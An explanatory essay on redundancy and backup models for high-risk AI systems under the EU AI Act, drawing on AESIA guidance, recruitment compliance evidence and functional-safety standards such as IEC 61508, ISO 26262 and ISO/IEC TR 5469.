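The guide recommends keeping copies locally and elsewhere, ideally on a second device or in secure cloud storage. A deployer that installs the system on its own premises must follow the provider's installation and maintenance instructions exactly. The advice on automatic shutdown suits only systems whose tasks can wait.

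A hospital that buys a finished sorting system is its deployer. But the hospital in the example wrote its own prompt and connected a hosted model to its booking software, so it would probably be the provider as well. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) explains that a company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's general-purpose model is responsible for the system's compliance. The hospital would therefore have to account for the faults of a model it can't inspect, and for those of a second such model if it rented a backup from another company.

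### Several data centres and one wrong answer

AESIA illustrates redundancy with a system that helps police detect false complaints. Citizens must be able to file a complaint at any police station at any time, so the provider runs the system in several data centres. If one fails, the others keep it running. The system also adds capacity when demand rises.

This protects availability, but it doesn't help a citizen whose true complaint the model classifies as false, because every centre runs the same model. The guide calls this misclassification especially serious.

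Releases are another shared cause of failure for the data centres. A release tool tests each version, including its accuracy, and then distributes it across the infrastructure, so a fault that the tests miss reaches every centre. The guide recommends elsewhere that a new model be tried on a small group of users first, which would limit the damage.

Other parts of AESIA's example deal with wrong classifications, mostly by preventing or removing faults before release. The provider changes 5 per cent of the words in sample complaints and checks whether the classification stays the same. It also compares the model's answers with those of a simple function based on word counts.

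The word-count function could be more useful if it also ran during normal operation and an officer read every complaint on which its result differed from the model's. The police would then have a second check that works differently from the model, at almost no cost, although a crude function might differ from the model so often that the officers couldn't keep up.

The guide's other example, a system that ranks employees for promotion, comes closer to tolerating wrong answers. Some employees may get a poor score only because their records are incomplete. The system flags these records for staff to correct and produces a second ranking that uses estimates for the missing information. Since a fault in any of several data sources could cause the gaps, these measures work without anyone having to foresee each fault.

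### What an assessor could ask for

Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 into questions meant to help providers of recruitment systems collect evidence that they comply. In the systems they consider, software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision.

Suppose such a system has a second scoring model as a backup. The table applies the same seven articles to it.

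| Article | Evidence about the backup |
|---|---|
| 9, risk management | The failures the provider considered, and why the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 10, data | Test CVs that resemble those of real applicants |
| 11, documentation | The conditions under which the software switches models |
| 12, records | A log of which model scored each applicant |
| 13, information for deployers | Instructions for recruiters when scoring stops |
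| 14, human oversight | Proof that recruiters can work without the ranking |
| 15, robustness | Results of failover drills, and the share of test CVs that both models score wrongly |

The log matters even if both models are equally good. If the main model scores half the applicants and then fails, the backup may score the other half more generously. The shortlist would then depend on who applied before the outage. With the log, the provider can find the affected applicants and rescore them all with one model.

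The assessor should also test the whole chain of components. Nolte and colleagues argue that Article 15 requires assessing each component separately and then combining the results into an overall one. They mention dependence between components as a complication, but for a backup it is the main issue. If the software that reads CVs drops the second column of a page, the primary and backup scoring models both receive the same incomplete CV, however well each performs in its own test.

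A provider can measure shared mistakes on its own test CVs, but it usually can't find out whether two model companies trained on the same data. Punzi and colleagues warn that such gaps in information can prevent a provider from proving compliance. These gaps also leave recruiters less able to supervise the system.

### Standards that tie redundancy to risk

Machine and vehicle engineers have long worked under stricter rules. Functional safety standards specify how reliable a protective function must be and limit how engineers may achieve that reliability.

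The general standard, IEC 61508, uses four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Suppose a chemical tank would overflow once every two years without an automatic shut-off, and the operator can tolerate one overflow in 1,000 years. The shut-off may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which falls within SIL 2's range of one in 100 to one in 1,000.

Calculating a low failure rate is not enough. IEC 61508 also sets a minimum hardware fault tolerance, the number of hardware faults that a function must survive. A single controller has a fault tolerance of 0. Two controllers that can each close the valve alone have 1, and so do three controllers that vote by majority. The required number depends partly on the share of failures that are harmless or that the equipment detects itself. One row of the standard's table for complex equipment, such as microprocessors,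 reads:

| Harmless or detected failures | Fault tolerance 0 | Fault tolerance 1 | Fault tolerance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 99 per cent | Up to SIL 2 | Up to SIL 3 | Up to SIL 4 |

With equipment of this quality, one controller is enough for the tank. If an overflow could kill people nearby and the function had to meet SIL 3, the engineers would have to add a second controller or replace the first with one that is better at detecting its own failures, however reliable the first was.

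ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, grades requirements from A to D, with D the most demanding. The grade depends on how badly a failure could hurt people, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could still control the vehicle.

Engineers may split a grade D requirement between two independent parts. For example, if a car must never brake hard without reason, two parts could each meet that requirement at grade B, or one could meet it at C and the other at A. Each part must meet the requirement alone. The engineers also have to show that no shared cause can make both parts fail and that a failure of one can't spread to the other. Two copies of the same program therefore don't normally qualify.

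One permitted split is particularly useful for AI because a simple part can carry the full grade D while the other part needs only ordinary quality management. A learned model could then decide when to brake, provided that a separate, verified program with its own sensors blocks any hard braking those sensors don't justify. This arrangement resembles the Simplex architecture.

### Why these rules fit learned models poorly

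The fault tolerance table covers hardware, whose failure rate engineers can measure. A second processor running the same model would meet the table's requirements but wouldn't correct any of the model's mistakes.

For software, the standards rely mainly on careful development, in which engineers write down what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code and test it. Nobody can write a complete specification for recognizing an urgent letter, and a requirement to recognize giant cell arteritis can't be traced to any line of code in a language model. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI even to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

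ISO 26262 has a further gap because it covers only malfunctions. A vision system that mistakes a white lorry for the sky may be working as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases.

The numerical targets in IEC 61508 are also far out of reach. Nobody would apply the standard to referral letters, but the comparison shows the size of the gap. For functions in constant use, even SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The hospital's model misreads an urgent letter every five days, more than 800 times as often. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a better model met the target, the hospital would need it to read about 125,000 urgent letters without a mistake, and that many would take 34 years to arrive.

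ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report published in 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify, and no known set of methods is enough for Class III. A small decision tree that an engineer can read might belong to Class I, while a large language model probably belongs to Class III.

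The report also grades how AI is used, from making decisions inside a safety function to being so well separated from the safety function that the AI can't affect it. A provider with a Class III model can therefore reduce the problem by moving the model out of the safety function. The report describes ways to do this, such as a conventional program that keeps the AI within safe limits or a monitor that switches to a backup. It also discusses redundant models of different designs.

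A technical report provides information but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts, with requirements, guidance and examples. It would give engineers requirements to comply with, but it wouldn't include the methods needed for Class III, because researchers haven't found them.

### Fixed rules or judgement

The best argument for fixed rules is that outsiders can check compliance. An inspector can count controllers much more easily than assess a provider's claim that its remaining risk is acceptable. The provider also has a reason to judge that risk leniently, since it pays for the backup while other people bear most of the risk. Nolte and colleagues cite the Commission's own view that careful companies would make their products work without the law, which is needed to make substandard ones improve.

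Fixed rules also work when nobody knows the failure rate. If regulators required every hospital to be able to sort letters for four weeks without its main model, no one would have to estimate how often governments cut off access to models.

The argument for judgement is that a fixed rule can require the wrong backup. Suppose the law required two models for every high-risk system. The hospital could comply by renting a standby model, but might then have no money left to pay doctors to read doubtful letters. Another company could comply by using two differently branded products that run on the same model. The rules for controllers work because engineers have decades of experience with how controllers fail, which nobody has with current models.

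For AI, the stronger case is for leaving the choice of backup to judgement and setting fixed rules for proving that it works. ISO 26262 already combines the two by letting engineers choose how to split a requirement but always requiring them to show that the parts are independent. The coming EU standard on robustness could likewise require every provider that relies on a backup to measure how often the backup fails on the same inputs as the main system. The hospital could do this in an afternoon by running its sorted letters through both models.
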